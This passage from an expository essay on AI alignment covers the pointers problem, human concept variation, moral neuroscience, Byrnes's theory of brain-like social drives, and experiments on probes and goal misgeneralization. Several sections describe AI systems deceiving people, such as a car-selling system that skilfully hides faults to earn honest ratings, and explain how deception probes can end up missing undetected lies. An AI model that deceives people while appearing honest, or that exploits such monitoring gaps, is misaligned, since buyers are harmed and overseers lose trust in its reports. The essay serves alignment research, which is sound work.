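3. What people value is therefore a function of latent variables in their own models. It is not a function of their observations, nor of the basic physics of the world, which people had values long before they knew about.
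4. Another model may have no matching variable, and there may be nothing in the world for the variable to refer to. Someone may sincerely want ghosts to be happy.

A system can therefore take on a person's value only if something in its own model corresponds to the variable in her model. The pointers problem is to identify that thing, if it exists, and to define "corresponds".

Wentworth states this for an idealised person who reasons perfectly with the information she has. She chooses the action *A* that maximises

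E[*u*(*X*) | do(*A*)]

where *X* stands for all the variables in her world-model, *u* gives the value she places on them, "do(*A*)" means that she carries out the action, and E is an average over what she thinks may happen. Most of *X* is hidden from her, so she never learns the true value of *u*. She also doesn't have to calculate *u* for the whole world. She only has to work out how it changes with the things her action affects, so she can care about the happiness of people she has never thought about.

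An observer can learn only a limited amount about *u* from her choices, because they depend on her estimates, mistakes included, and don't show how much she values things she cannot affect. Asking her doesn't fully solve the problem either. In Wentworth's example, an AI system shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. Some of those worlds contain a genocide in a distant country, but people notice it only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The system may conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news. *The pointers problem distilled*, a shorter restatement of the argument, argues more generally that a system that optimises for human feedback will optimise for people's estimates of how well things are going.

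To see how this would affect honesty, suppose an AI system sells 100 used cars, ten of which have a hidden fault. Each buyer then says whether the system was honest.

| What the system does | Honest sales | Buyers who report honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals every fault | 100 | 100 |
| Hides the faults clumsily | 90 | 96 |
| Hides the faults skilfully | 90 | 100 |

Training on the buyers' reports penalises clumsy concealment, but the buyers can't tell skilful concealment from honesty. If the system's reward includes sales revenue and hiding faults raises that revenue even slightly, training will favour skilful concealment.

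The system could instead describe its possible actions and let people rank those, but Wentworth doubts this would work. People can't foresee all the effects of a complicated action, and some actions may not fit into their world-models at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern one. If the AI system uses the human's world-model, he argues, it may predict badly, but if it uses a better model of its own, that model may not contain the variables the human cares about.

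This is a conceptual argument about an idealised reasoner, not an experimental result. It is also more worrying for some values than for others. Ghosts are the worst case because nothing in the world corresponds to them. Wentworth himself thinks many human concepts do pick out real patterns. Examining one tree tells an observer something about other trees, so even an alien with a very different model would have reason to form a similar concept. This idea is known as natural abstractions. Honest dealing seems more like trees than ghosts, since the concept helps anyone who wants to predict people. But a concept that is useful for predicting people might still differ from theirs in the cases they care about.

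Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, adds in a comment on Wentworth's post that nobody should settle the correspondence from outside. People often discover that something they valued was not what they thought, and they have views about how to respond. Demski wants an AI system to learn which ways of revising concepts people would endorse after reflection. This seems reasonable, but it gives the system another value concept to learn, namely what people would endorse.

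### How much people's concepts differ

Wentworth's argument is about one person's values. A designer also has to ask whether different people mean the same concept by the same word.

Marti and colleagues tested this with much simpler words. They gave each of 1,799 people in the United States a single word, the name of one of ten animals or one of ten American politicians. A participant whose word was "finch", for example, had to say whether a whale or a penguin was more similar to a finch. Each participant judged 36 such pairs twice. Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer.

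People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, but two people chosen at random agreed only 50% of the time. The consistency of each person's answers shows that people weren't guessing, even though guessing would also produce 50% agreement. The researchers then grouped participants with similar answers, using a statistical method that adds a group only when the data justify the extra complexity. With samples of up to 100 people per word, they found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 versions of each politician.

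They estimated how many versions exist in the whole population with a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. If many groups contain only one person, the sample has probably missed many versions. The estimates ranged from about 6 to 50 versions per word. The chance that two randomly chosen people shared a version was between 14% and 70% for the animals and between 13% and 33% for the politicians.

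Participants typically expected about two-thirds of people to agree with them, even on questions where hardly anyone did. Their guesses rose a little only when real agreement was very high.

A second experiment used a different method and gave similar results. A thousand people said whether adjectives such as "smart" applied to the animals or politicians, and the researchers found 6 to 11 versions of the concept of each animal and 6 to 16 of each politician. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful.

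These numbers depend on the method, and they don't show that people disagree about which birds are penguins, because two people can identify the same animals but judge their similarities differently. By contrast, *How the mind sees the world* reports a finding by Hebart and colleagues that different people represent objects alike, along a few meaningful dimensions. Both findings could be true if people use much the same dimensions but weight them differently.

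Marti and colleagues found that people's concepts of politicians varied more than their concepts of animals. This suggests that concepts tied to people's convictions vary more, so "fairness" may well have many versions. But the study did not test any value words, so this is an inference from names to values. If it holds, a system that learned from many people might form several concepts of fairness, or an average one that nobody holds.

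### Moral judgement in the brain

Brain scans offer more direct evidence about moral concepts, though they cannot easily separate the concept from the feelings that go with it. *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology* (Hopp, Amir and colleagues, 2023) reports scans of 64 people as they judged short descriptions of bad behaviour. For comparison, participants also judged breaches of mere convention, such as drinking coffee with a spoon. The study tested moral foundations theory, which divides morality into several innate concerns. UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain* lists six: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

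Moral violations of every kind activated brain regions that people also use to think about other people's minds. This fits the idea that moral concepts depend on beliefs and intentions. But within these shared regions, each moral concern had its own fine-grained pattern of activity, spread across the cortex, and a computer model could identify the concern a person was judging from its pattern. Responses also differed between liberals and conservatives.

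Hopp's doctoral dissertation, *Moral Idiosynchrony* (2021), gives more detail on what appear to be the same 64 people, who read 98 descriptions in eight categories. Hopp trained a classifier on 63 people's brain activity and tested it on the remaining person, repeating this for each person. In all the regions he had selected, the classifier could tell moral violations from conventional ones better than chance. This suggests that the patterns are at least partly shared across people.

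Hopp also compared the brain patterns with several ways of organising the descriptions. In most regions, the simple division between moral and conventional violations fitted best. The separate moral categories and a measure of similarity in meaning from a language-processing network fitted less well. All the correlations were small.

A later preprint from this line of research, *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature Robustly Predicts Graded Computations of Moral Wrongness*, makes a stronger case for a common code. Using four sets of scans from more than one culture, it reports a distributed pattern of brain activity that predicts how wrong a person will judge an act to be. The researchers found the pattern in 64 people and then checked it in groups of 30, 27 and 30.

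People therefore seem to share many of the brain mechanisms for judging wrongness, even if they disagree about what is wrong. This doesn't give a designer a single human concept of fairness to copy. The participants in the 2023 study were mostly young adults from around Santa Barbara (Dolan, 2023, *New neuroscience research provides fascinating insights into the mystery of moral cognition*), so it probably missed much of the variation between cultures. The pattern for wrongness also partly overlaps with the patterns for negative feelings and disgust, so it may reflect how much people mind an act as well as how they understand it, and a designer needs to separate the two.

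### The argument from language models

The success of language models is a good reason to think that value concepts are easier to learn than all this suggests. A current model can explain why a seller who keeps quiet about a fault may be deceiving the buyer, and why planning a surprise party is not much of a betrayal. It can also describe how various groups of people understand fairness. It learned to do this mostly by predicting text, without being given a definition of honesty or fairness. This suggests that a system with enough evidence about people will form such concepts without special help.

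Text may even help with the hardest distinction in the table of cases, between being honest and not being caught. Someone who watches a successful lie usually sees nothing wrong, but a novelist can tell the reader that a character is lying while everyone else in the story believes him. A system that reads many novels therefore gets many examples of lies that go undetected. A brain-like system could read too, and it might then form concepts closer to human ones than if it had only watched people.

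If a system understands English, its designers could also try to solve the pointers problem by describing the concept they want in words. This seems likely to work better in clear cases than in unclear ones. For example, the system's concept of honesty might rule out only false statements while the designer's also rules out misleading silence, and the designer could talk with the system for a long time without noticing the difference. Participants in the animal and politician experiments overestimated how far others agreed with them, even though they were judging familiar things in a shared language. A designer could similarly overestimate how closely a system's concepts match their own.

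Even a perfect match between the system's concept and the human one would not show what the system wants. Suppose a car-selling system's only reward is buyers' ratings. When someone asks it about honesty, it writes an excellent essay. When it has a faulty car to sell, it uses the same understanding to work out what the buyer will notice and which half-truth will satisfy him. A more accurate concept of honesty would help it deceive buyers more effectively. The quality of the essay shows that the system has the concept, but not whether dishonest plans have lower valence for it.

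Knowing a value and acting on it may be less separate in language models, because the people they imitate often act on their values. Byrnes doesn't expect imitation to link the two in a brain-like system.

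## Why learned concepts carry no labels, and how brains attach feelings to them

Most people mind being lied to or insulted, so brains must have some way of linking what a person understands to what she feels. Suppose a woman cooks dinner for her family, and her cousin asks, "Did you really make this yourself?" The question would be a compliment from an admiring guest, but from this cousin it is an insult, and she feels hurt before she has thought of a reply. The words are the same in both cases, so the feeling must depend on what she has learned about her cousin, even though nobody taught her to feel hurt.

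Byrnes treats cases like this as a puzzle about wiring. His argument, in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), runs roughly as follows:

1. The cortex learns from scratch, so everything the woman knows about cooking, sarcasm and her cousin comes from experience.
2. Experience and chance determine which of her neurons come to represent "he is mocking me".
3. Her genes were in place before any of this happened, so they cannot specify which neurons those will be.
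4. She nevertheless has an innate tendency to react to being mocked.
5. Some process during her life must therefore connect those neurons to that reaction.

Byrnes calls this the *symbol grounding problem*. The entries in the world-model have no labels; his example is "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". A programmer writing a reward function has the same problem as the genes.

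The location of a concept is partly predictable. Some regions of the cortex receive mainly sound and others mainly vision, so genes can encode roughly what kind of data a pattern in a given region concerns. But *Neuroscience of human social instincts* points out that this isn't enough to assign the right feelings. Hearing that Xiu finds you attractive may call for a very different feeling from hearing that Fang does, even though both involve the same kinds of data.

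The claim that the reaction is innate also needs support, because a child could learn to mind mockery from its consequences, for example if the people who mock her also refuse to share their food. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that social motives must ultimately come from the Steering Subsystem, just as hunger does. MuZero, a game-playing program that learns by reward and planning, would act at random forever if its reward were always zero. Researchers have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate parenting and aggression. These are good evidence that motives need some innate source, but the dislike of mockery may not have its own, since Byrnes allows that desires can come from innate rewards indirectly. *Central questions for social neuroscience research* (2026), an editorial in The Journal of Neuroscience, treats the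 division between innate and learned parts of social states as a question the field is only beginning to answer.

### Does the cortex start out empty?

The premise that the cortex learns from scratch is the most disputed. Evidence that the brain is "plastic", meaning that experience changes it, isn't enough to establish this premise, because experience could also change a brain full of innate knowledge. Practically every algorithm changes some stored values as it runs, as a video game does when it tracks a player's health.

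Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist, explicitly endorses the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes expects that Hawkins and many of the people who build computer models of the cortex would mostly agree. Some of the evidence for this idea comes from rewired animals. *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem* (Pickett, Nain and colleagues, 2025) cites work suggesting that if a newborn ferret's auditory cortex receives visual input instead of sound, it can learn to see. A region that can do either job probably doesn't depend on detailed innate knowledge of sounds, but it could still start with more general knowledge, for example that the world contains solid objects.

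Byrnes names several groups of opponents to the idea that the cortex starts out empty. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that evolution built specialised modules into the mind. Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as a kind of probabilistic program would probably also reject the idea. Others, who speak of "evolutionary pretraining", accept that the cortex resembles an artificial neural network but think evolution has already trained it to do useful things from birth.

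Some instincts seem to involve concepts, which is a good reason to take the opponents seriously. Pickett and colleagues tell an anecdote about a beaver that people raised in their house from infancy. It built a dam out of household items, though nobody had taught it how. An innate module could explain this if it specified everything, from what a branch looks like to how to move it. But the house had no branches, and such a module would presumably fail if its input arrived in a different form, as it did for the ferrets. The beaver seems to have applied an innate drive to objects it had learned about, which is the ability Byrnes wants to explain.

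If the opponents are partly right, the argument holds for only some concepts. Genes could wire a feeling directly to an innate concept of a face, or perhaps of being cheated, but they could hardly wire one to the concept of a sarcastic question about dinner.

The designers of an AI system that starts from random numbers face the symbol grounding problem whether or not brains have innate concepts, but the dispute about brains matters more for the solution. If human motives rely on innate concepts, humans are not proof that motives can attach to a completely unlabelled world-model. A designer who wanted to copy the brain might then have to build in some concepts first.

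### How a crude detector can train a better one

Byrnes's solution starts with a simple detector that genes can build in the Steering Subsystem. One such circuit responds to small, skittering things by making a person jumpy. It contains no concept of a spider and also responds to centipedes.

A *thought assessor* does the rest. This is a learned detector that reads the current thought and predicts one quantity, in this case jumpiness. Whenever the innate circuit fires, the assessor strengthens its connections from whatever is active in the world-model at that moment. Byrnes doesn't commit to a formula, but the simplest textbook version is

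*p* = Σ *wᵢcᵢ*

*wᵢ*(new) = *wᵢ* + α(*s* − *p*)*cᵢ*

where *cᵢ* is the activity of pattern *i* in the world-model, *wᵢ* is the strength of its connection to the assessor, *p* is the prediction, *s* is the reaction that actually occurs, and α is the learning rate.

In one of Byrnes's examples, a spider jumps out from an old exercise bike in a basement. Suppose four patterns are active besides the spider: exercise bikes in general, this bike, this basement and this dim light. If every connection starts at 0, α is 0.1 and *s* is 1, each connection rises to 0.1. When the person next sees that bike in the same place and light, those four connections add up to a prediction of 0.4 and she feels uneasy. If she instead sees a bike in a bright gym, only the general pattern is active, so the prediction is 0.1, which she may not notice. Nothing jumps out at the gym, so *s* is 0 and that connection falls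 to 0.09. Spiders are present nearly every time the innate circuit fires, so their connection keeps growing.

The genes only have to specify where the assessor sends its output, not which neurons represent spiders. The output goes to the Steering Subsystem, which the genes also build. The assessor's prediction can then trigger the reaction by itself. That is why a person may shudder when a friend tells her there is a spider behind her.

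If the person is daydreaming about a singer when the spider appears, the assessor could learn to link the singer with fear. Byrnes proposes that the innate circuit also pulls the person's attention to the spider, which prevents some of these mistakes because the daydream has ended by the time the assessor learns.

### Imprinting

In goslings, the learning has a deadline. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling becomes attached to a prominent object it sees and follows it around, a process called filial imprinting. The object is almost always its mother, but geese have also imprinted on boots and boxes.

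*Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* gives a possible explanation. A simple visual circuit in the gosling's brain detects anything roughly like a mother. During those few hours, the circuit trains an assessor to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at. The learning rate then drops to zero, so the assessor keeps what it has learned. Its output goes to a circuit that rewards the gosling for staying close to that object. Byrnes says he knows little about geese and offers this as speculation about how imprinting could work.

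A gosling that has imprinted on a boot shows what happens when the detector is wrong. Its assessor has learned exactly what the detector trained it to learn, so the gosling follows the boot as faithfully as it would have followed its mother.

If the patterns in the gosling's world-model shift as it grows, an assessor that has stopped learning may respond to the wrong ones. But if the assessor kept learning, the gosling might become attached to something else that looked roughly like a mother.

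### From one's own feelings to other people's

A simple circuit can detect a face or a voice, but not an insult, because insults have no particular look or sound. In Byrnes's theory of social instincts, feelings let the brain go from detecting faces to responding to insults.

It begins with the woman's own feelings. Her cortex forms unlabelled concepts of her bodily states, such as tension or pleasure, and her Steering Subsystem has signals for the states themselves. An assessor can therefore learn which concept goes with which signal. The latest version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* calls this assessor an "interoceptive concept finder", interoception being the sense of one's own body. It learns only while she is paying attention to how she feels. When she reads a novel with an angry hero, her concept of anger may be active although she is calm, and learning from such moments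 would weaken the link between the concept and the signal. Byrnes compares the concept finder to a linear probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept inside a neural network.

The theory then explains how the same assessor can read someone else's feelings:

- Over the years, the woman notices that she smiles when she is pleased, so her world-model links smiling with pleasure.
- Her brain has innate detectors for other people, which respond to faces, voices and ways of walking. They trigger what Byrnes calls the "social attention reflex", which cuts off her attention to her own feelings for a fraction of a second.
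- During that moment, her concepts of feelings can respond to the other person. If he is smiling, her concept of pleasure becomes weakly active.
- The concept finder signals "pleasure" as usual. Because the reflex is active, the Steering Subsystem treats the signal as being about him.

This gives the Steering Subsystem something to react to. Byrnes suggests that if the woman sees the person as a friend, his pleasure raises the valence of her thought and his displeasure lowers it, and that the effect is reversed if she sees him as an enemy. One circuit would then produce both compassion and spite. The effect is stronger with people who matter a lot to her, such as her boss.

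The same circuit could explain why insults hurt. The reflex fires most reliably when someone looks at her or speaks to her, and that person is usually thinking about her at the time. She therefore learns to want people to be pleased *with her*, as well as wanting them to be pleased. When her cousin turns to her with his question, she reads displeasure in him while he is judging her cooking.

These circuits can respond only to feelings. If the woman imagines that her cousin is looking at a saxophone, her Steering Subsystem cannot use that information, because it has no signal for saxophones. It presumably has no signal for honesty either. If the theory is right, people come to care about honesty indirectly, for example by picturing how others would feel about them if a lie came out.

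Byrnes acknowledges that much of this is untested. He regards the innate detectors and the assessors as "rock-solid", feels "pretty good" about the concept finder and the reading of other people's feelings, and calls the particular circuits for compassion and status "much more new and speculative". He can only guess where in the hypothalamus the social attention reflex might be, and suggests that researchers narrow the search by finding an innate face detector and following its outgoing connections.

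The animal evidence fits the theory but doesn't favour it over simpler ones. Rats will free a trapped rat, but only if they feel friendly towards it. Byrnes concedes that this may not involve empathy, since rats might simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

One reader questioned whether the thoughts "I'm happy" and "she's happy" overlap enough for this to work, and suggested that people have innate reactions to facial expressions instead. Byrnes compares the two thoughts to "I am juggling" and "you are juggling", which differ but share the concept of juggling. He also notes that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, which would be surprising if those intuitions depended on seeing faces. This is a fair point against facial expressions as the main explanation, but blind people could still rely on innate reactions to tone of voice.

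### An instinct in an artificial network

Pickett and colleagues tested a different solution in small conventional neural networks. They wanted to build in a reaction to a particular concept before training, without knowing how the network would represent it.

Their network received a sequence of two million images, each standing for one letter of English Wikipedia text. The images showed handwritten letters with their pixels scrambled, so the network could not rely on their shapes. In a second version, each letter had its own kind of photograph, such as apples for *a*, beds for *f* and buses for *n*. The network received no labels showing which letter an image stood for or which images stood for the same letter. It had to detect "fnord", a nonsense word from a series of novels in which people innately fear it.

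The researchers built in one piece of knowledge, a table of how often each letter follows each other letter in English. The letter *h*, for example, follows *t* about 14% of the time. For each image, the network estimates the probability *e*(*x*) that it shows letter *x*. The table then predicts the next letter:

*d*(*y*) = Σ Bi(*y*|*x*) *e*(*x*)

where the sum runs over all letters *x*, and Bi(*y*|*x*) is the frequency with which *y* follows *x*. Training adjusts the network so that this prediction picks out the image that really came next from all the others. If the network confuses *h* with *l*, its predictions after *t* will be poor. The frequencies of single letters can't correct this mistake, because *h* and *l* are almost equally common.

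A simple fixed detector then multiplies the probabilities of *f*, *n*, *o*, *r* and *d* in five successive images. Half the test sequences were "fnord", so guessing would be right half the time.

| What the network had to go on | "fnord" in handwriting | "fnord" in photographs | Single handwritten letters | Single photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of letter pairs | 99.9% | 85.5% | 82.1% | 23.8% |
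| Frequencies of single letters | 64.1% | 56.1% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| Correct labels | not tested | not tested | 82.3% | 33.4% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 50% | 50% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

On handwriting, the network did almost as well without labels as the same kind of network did with them. The method also worked with 2,000 other trigger words, including random strings that never appeared in the training text, averaging 99.1% on handwriting and 83.7% on photographs.

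Most training runs got stuck on a wrong assignment of images to letters, so the researchers trained 64 networks from different random starting points and kept the one that fitted the table best, which they could do without labels. They also had to give the detector the expected frequency of the trigger word.

This result qualifies the argument about genes, because a designer who cannot know where a concept will be may still be able to find it from how it relates to other concepts. But the experiment had only 26 concepts, and the designers knew exactly how often each followed another. A similar table for a vocabulary of 30,000 words would have almost a billion entries, and nobody has a table for honesty, promises and trust. Pickett and colleagues suspect that larger webs of concepts would make mistakes less likely, but say this needs further experiments. For example, a robot that took dogs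 for "trash" would have nothing left to match with "leash" or "tail". Their network also only detects the word, and attaching a reward to the detector would be a further step.

### Human-like social drives for AI

If Byrnes is right about people, AI developers might also be able to attach motives to learned concepts without locating those concepts. But the human method relies on detectors that are easy to fool, as the boots show, and its results vary.

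Byrnes suggests a possible reason for the variation. Someone who barely reacts to people in the distance but reacts strongly to eye contact will mostly experience others' feelings when those feelings are about her. She may grow up with a strong wish for admiration and less compassion. Many autistic people find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it, which might have the opposite effect. Byrnes hasn't checked the first prediction. Two AI systems with the same reward circuit could likewise develop different motives because different events had triggered it. A careful upbringing may not prevent this, since he expects a system that keeps learning to settle into whatever habits suit the real world, much as grown children do when they move away.

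In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes proposes giving an AI system two of these drives. *Sympathy Reward* gives the system a positive reward when it thinks someone it regards as a friend is feeling good, and a negative one when it thinks that person is suffering. *Approval Reward* does the same when the other person is thinking about the system. He would leave out the versions that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

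Sympathy Reward alone would be dangerous. A car-selling system with this drive would want its buyers to be happy, so it might hide a car's faults from them. In Byrnes's own, more extreme example, a powerful system might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this. He argues that in people it grows into pride in being honest and helpful and in respecting what others want.

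But Approval Reward could also produce a system that only wants to seem honest. Byrnes thinks this is the more likely result if the system seeks only a particular person's approval, because how it appears to that person is easier to learn than honesty itself. He therefore looks for another source of pride. People who love wine tend to admire others who know about it and take pride in their own knowledge. A system with an innate dislike of confusion might similarly come to admire clear thinking and take pride in telling people the truth. He admits he doesn't fully understand how this happens in people.

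One objection Byrnes considers is that people may be honest only because they might be caught, in which case a system far more capable than its overseers would have no reason to be honest. He replies that he dislikes lying even to people who wouldn't mind, and is quite willing to annoy people by disagreeing openly. People also try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, who cannot catch them in a lie. Arguing against himself, he answers that people with unchecked power often behave badly. He concludes that some motives of this kind can survive a great imbalance of power, but only under certain conditions. His evidence is mostly introspection, which is a weak basis for predictions about a machine.

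Another objection is that the system's wish for people to be happy might slowly outweigh its honesty and respect. It could obey every social norm while gradually changing the norms until people accepted the heroin. Byrnes replies that a system capable of planning this would also notice what it was doing, and that its pride in respecting people would count against the plan. He thinks some strength of Sympathy Reward should have a useful effect without overwhelming everything else, but nobody knows what that strength is.

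The system must also apply its sympathy to the right things. It might ignore people, as most people ignore bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Developers have an advantage over evolution because they can use modern classifiers for faces and speech, but these classifiers won't fully solve the problem. People sometimes avoid thinking about a friend's suffering because it is unpleasant, and a system with the same drive would have the same incentive.

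Byrnes currently prefers a truth-seeking system that has drives of this kind and advises people. He expects this plan to fail, but the other plans he considers seem even worse to him.

The plan still requires developers to locate some concepts, because the reward circuit needs a signal when the system is thinking about someone's pleasure or pain. Byrnes considers three ways to provide this. Developers could give the system human-like emotions of its own and copy the concept finder. They could build the emotion concepts by hand, though he suspects this makes little sense, because most of the work lies in connecting each concept to everything else the system knows. Or they could let the system watch videos of people until it forms the concepts, then find and label them. He leans towards this last option, which would require developers to locate the concepts of pleasure and pain, though not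 necessarily honesty.

Developers must also decide when to stop training the system on labels, whether the labels come from an innate circuit or from a person marking examples. If they continue, the system may encounter situations in which the labels no longer match what the developers meant, as when a new technology makes it easy to look happy without being happy. If they stop, the system will keep learning about the world, and the concepts it connected to the labels may change their meaning. Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable.

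## Finding a value concept from labelled examples

To find one concept in an unlabelled world-model, developers can start with labelled examples. For deception, they collect short video clips, label each one as showing deception or not, and play the clips to the system while recording its internal activity. They then train a *probe*, or small classifier, to predict the labels from the recordings. If the probe also works on new clips, the recorded activity contains information that correlates with deception.

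The simplest version is a linear probe:

*p* = σ(*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *wₙzₙ* + *b*)

- *z*₁ to *zₙ* are the activities of *n* units in the system while it watches a clip.
- *w*₁ to *wₙ* are weights, one for each unit. A large positive weight means that activity in the unit counts strongly towards deception, and a negative weight means that it counts against.
- *b* is a constant that shifts the dividing line between "yes" and "no".
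- σ is the function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- *p* is the estimated probability that the clip shows deception.

Suppose there are only three units, with activities 2, 0 and 1, weights 1.5, −3 and 0.5, and *b* = −2. The sum is 3 + 0 + 0.5 − 2 = 1.5, so *p* is about 0.82. Training adjusts the weights and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for the clips marked as deception and close to 0 for the others. This doesn't require knowing what any single unit stands for. The trained weights show roughly where the network represents the concept.

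The test on new clips is essential. If developers record 16,000 units but have only 1,000 clips, a linear probe can almost always fit the training marks perfectly, even if the marks are random.

### Thought assessors as probes

Byrnes's thought assessors do much the same calculation, but an assessor stays attached while the system thinks and plans, and its output can affect the system's valence. Human brains have assessors for things like salivation and goosebumps, but Byrnes points out that programmers can choose which assessors an AI system has.

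He suggests letting the system watch YouTube videos that people have labelled moment by moment. Some assessors would learn to judge safety, for example whether a plan involves the system being helpful, deceiving someone, or tampering with its own learning process. Others would judge progress on the task, such as designing a better solar panel. He would then add 30,000 more assessors, one for every word in the dictionary, to give programmers a rough idea of what the system was thinking about. These would have no influence on the system.

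The dictionary assessors would show topics better than intentions. A plan to deceive a buyer and a plan to avoid deceiving him would both activate the assessor for "deceive". Byrnes expects specialists to improve on the scheme, perhaps with Cyc, a database of hundreds of thousands of hand-labelled concepts. He hopes so many assessors would add only about 1% to the computation, but he has no estimate to support this.

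A concept is easier to find if it has a familiar name. To find human flourishing, for example, developers could look for the pattern that becomes active whenever someone in a video says "human flourishing". Byrnes concedes that this pattern might instead represent a person saying those words, or a person saying them in a YouTube video. He would treat the pattern only as a candidate, then study when it is active and what it connects to.

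### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

The closest thing to a test on a brain-like system used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network is conventional but works together with a search through possible moves. The network started from random values and never learned from human games, so any human chess concepts in it can't have come from imitating people.

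McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained linear probes on the network's activity, which consists of 16,384 numbers in each of 20 layers. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on another 30,000. They defined a concept as anything a program could calculate from the board. Some concepts were simple, such as whether the player still had both bishops. Others came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for things like king safety and the overall strength of a position.

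The researchers scored numerical concepts by *r*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. For Stockfish's overall score, *r*² was very low before about 16,000 steps of AlphaZero's training, but by 64,000 steps it exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. They predicted many concepts more accurately from the inner layers than from the raw board, so the network had partly computed them.

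Probes for a few concepts, mostly to do with pawns, scored close to zero in every layer. AlphaZero may still have represented these concepts, because the researchers forced each probe to rely on few units, and such a probe could have missed a concept spread over many squares. Information about threats was easy to read in the early layers but harder to read in later ones, so a probe in a later layer could miss a concept that the system had used earlier.

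The largest errors were informative too. In 12 of the most extreme cases, the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search handles exchanges separately. The probe had apparently detected AlphaZero's own concept of a strong position, which differed slightly from the one in the labels. A system's concept of honesty could differ from its developers' concept in the same way, and the probe's errors would be a good place to look for this.

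These results make it more likely that a planning system's concepts will be readable with simple probes. But McGrath and colleagues warn that a probe may detect something that merely accompanies the concept, and that their evidence is correlational. They also had an advantage that nobody has with honesty, because a program could label as many positions as they liked without mistakes about the state of the board. A later paper on AlphaZero, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), looked for chess concepts that people did not already have, without using human labels.

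### Deceptions that succeed

The result depends heavily on the choice of clips. Suppose developers want a detector of deception and have 1,000 clips, 500 of which show deception. If someone discovers the deception in 490 of those 500, the developers may instead get a detector of *exposed* deception.

| Clips | Number | Correct answer | Answer from a detector of exposed deception |
|---|---|---|---|
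| No deception | 500 | no | no |
| Deception that someone exposes | 490 | yes | yes |
| Deception that succeeds | 10 | yes | no |

The detector of exposed deception is right on 990 of the 1,000 clips but misses every deception that succeeds. Setting aside some of the clips for testing won't reveal the problem, because the detector will be right on about 99% of those too.

Training slightly favours the right concept, which would score 100%, but other influences can easily outweigh ten clips. Exposure usually comes with shouting, tears or an awkward silence, so the system may respond to it more strongly than to a quiet lie. If the labellers carelessly mislabel even 2% of the clips, that adds 20 errors, twice the number of clips that separate the two concepts. And if the ten successful deceivers also fool the labellers, the labellers will mark those clips as honest, and the detector of exposed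 deception will score 100% while the detector of real deception scores only 99%.

The developers need more clips in which someone deceives another person and nobody in the scene finds out. If they add 490 of these, correctly labelled, a probe that detects only exposed deception will get just 990 of the 1,490 clips right, or 66%. They also need clips in which someone wrongly accuses an honest person, because the probe may instead have learned to detect accusations, which would also have given it 99% on the original set.

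Examples of successful deception are hard to collect because they usually go unnoticed. Footage of swindlers filmed years before their arrest is one source, but it includes only those who were eventually caught. Films show many undetected lies, but they often signal them to the audience with music or a close-up, and the probe could learn those signals instead of the deception itself. Researchers can stage deceptions in which they know all the facts, but the participants also know they are in an experiment.

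The clip must also contain enough information for the system to recognise the deception. If a salesman hides a fault and nothing on screen reveals this, the system's concept of deception should not activate. Labelling such a clip "deceptive" would train the probe to respond to something else, perhaps the presence of a salesman.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the early 2020s, researchers showed that a similar ambiguity could lead small game-playing agents to learn the wrong goal. These agents were conventional networks trained by reinforcement learning.

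*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward function had been correct throughout, but in training "get the coin" and "go right" had always led to the same reward.

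Counting coins is a poor way to detect this failure, because the coin is often on the agent's route. A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. *CoinRun* suggests that the small difference came from better survival skills, since the trained agent often ran past the coin.

Langosco and colleagues' agent had two learned parts, an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward. The critic plays roughly the role of valence in Byrnes's picture. When the researchers tested the critic on 950 game images, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was in view. They then changed the wall at the end so that the agent could pass through it. The critic gave its highest scores just before the wall, but in all 114 runs that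 reached the wall, the actor went through it and kept going right. The two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin, so developers who correctly identified what the critic valued would still have predicted the wrong behaviour.

More varied training largely solved the problem in CoinRun. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another replication, found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. A maze task required more variation. When Langosco's group trained an agent to find cheese near the top right corner, the agent kept using the location as a guide until the cheese's position varied over quite a large area.

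The 2% figure is less encouraging than it may look. Ten successful deceptions are also 2% of the 500 cases in the worked example, but the 2023 replication trained its agent on 100,000 game levels, and 2% of those would be 2,000 informative levels. Game levels are also easy to produce and label, because a programmer can move a coin with one line of code and always knows where it is.

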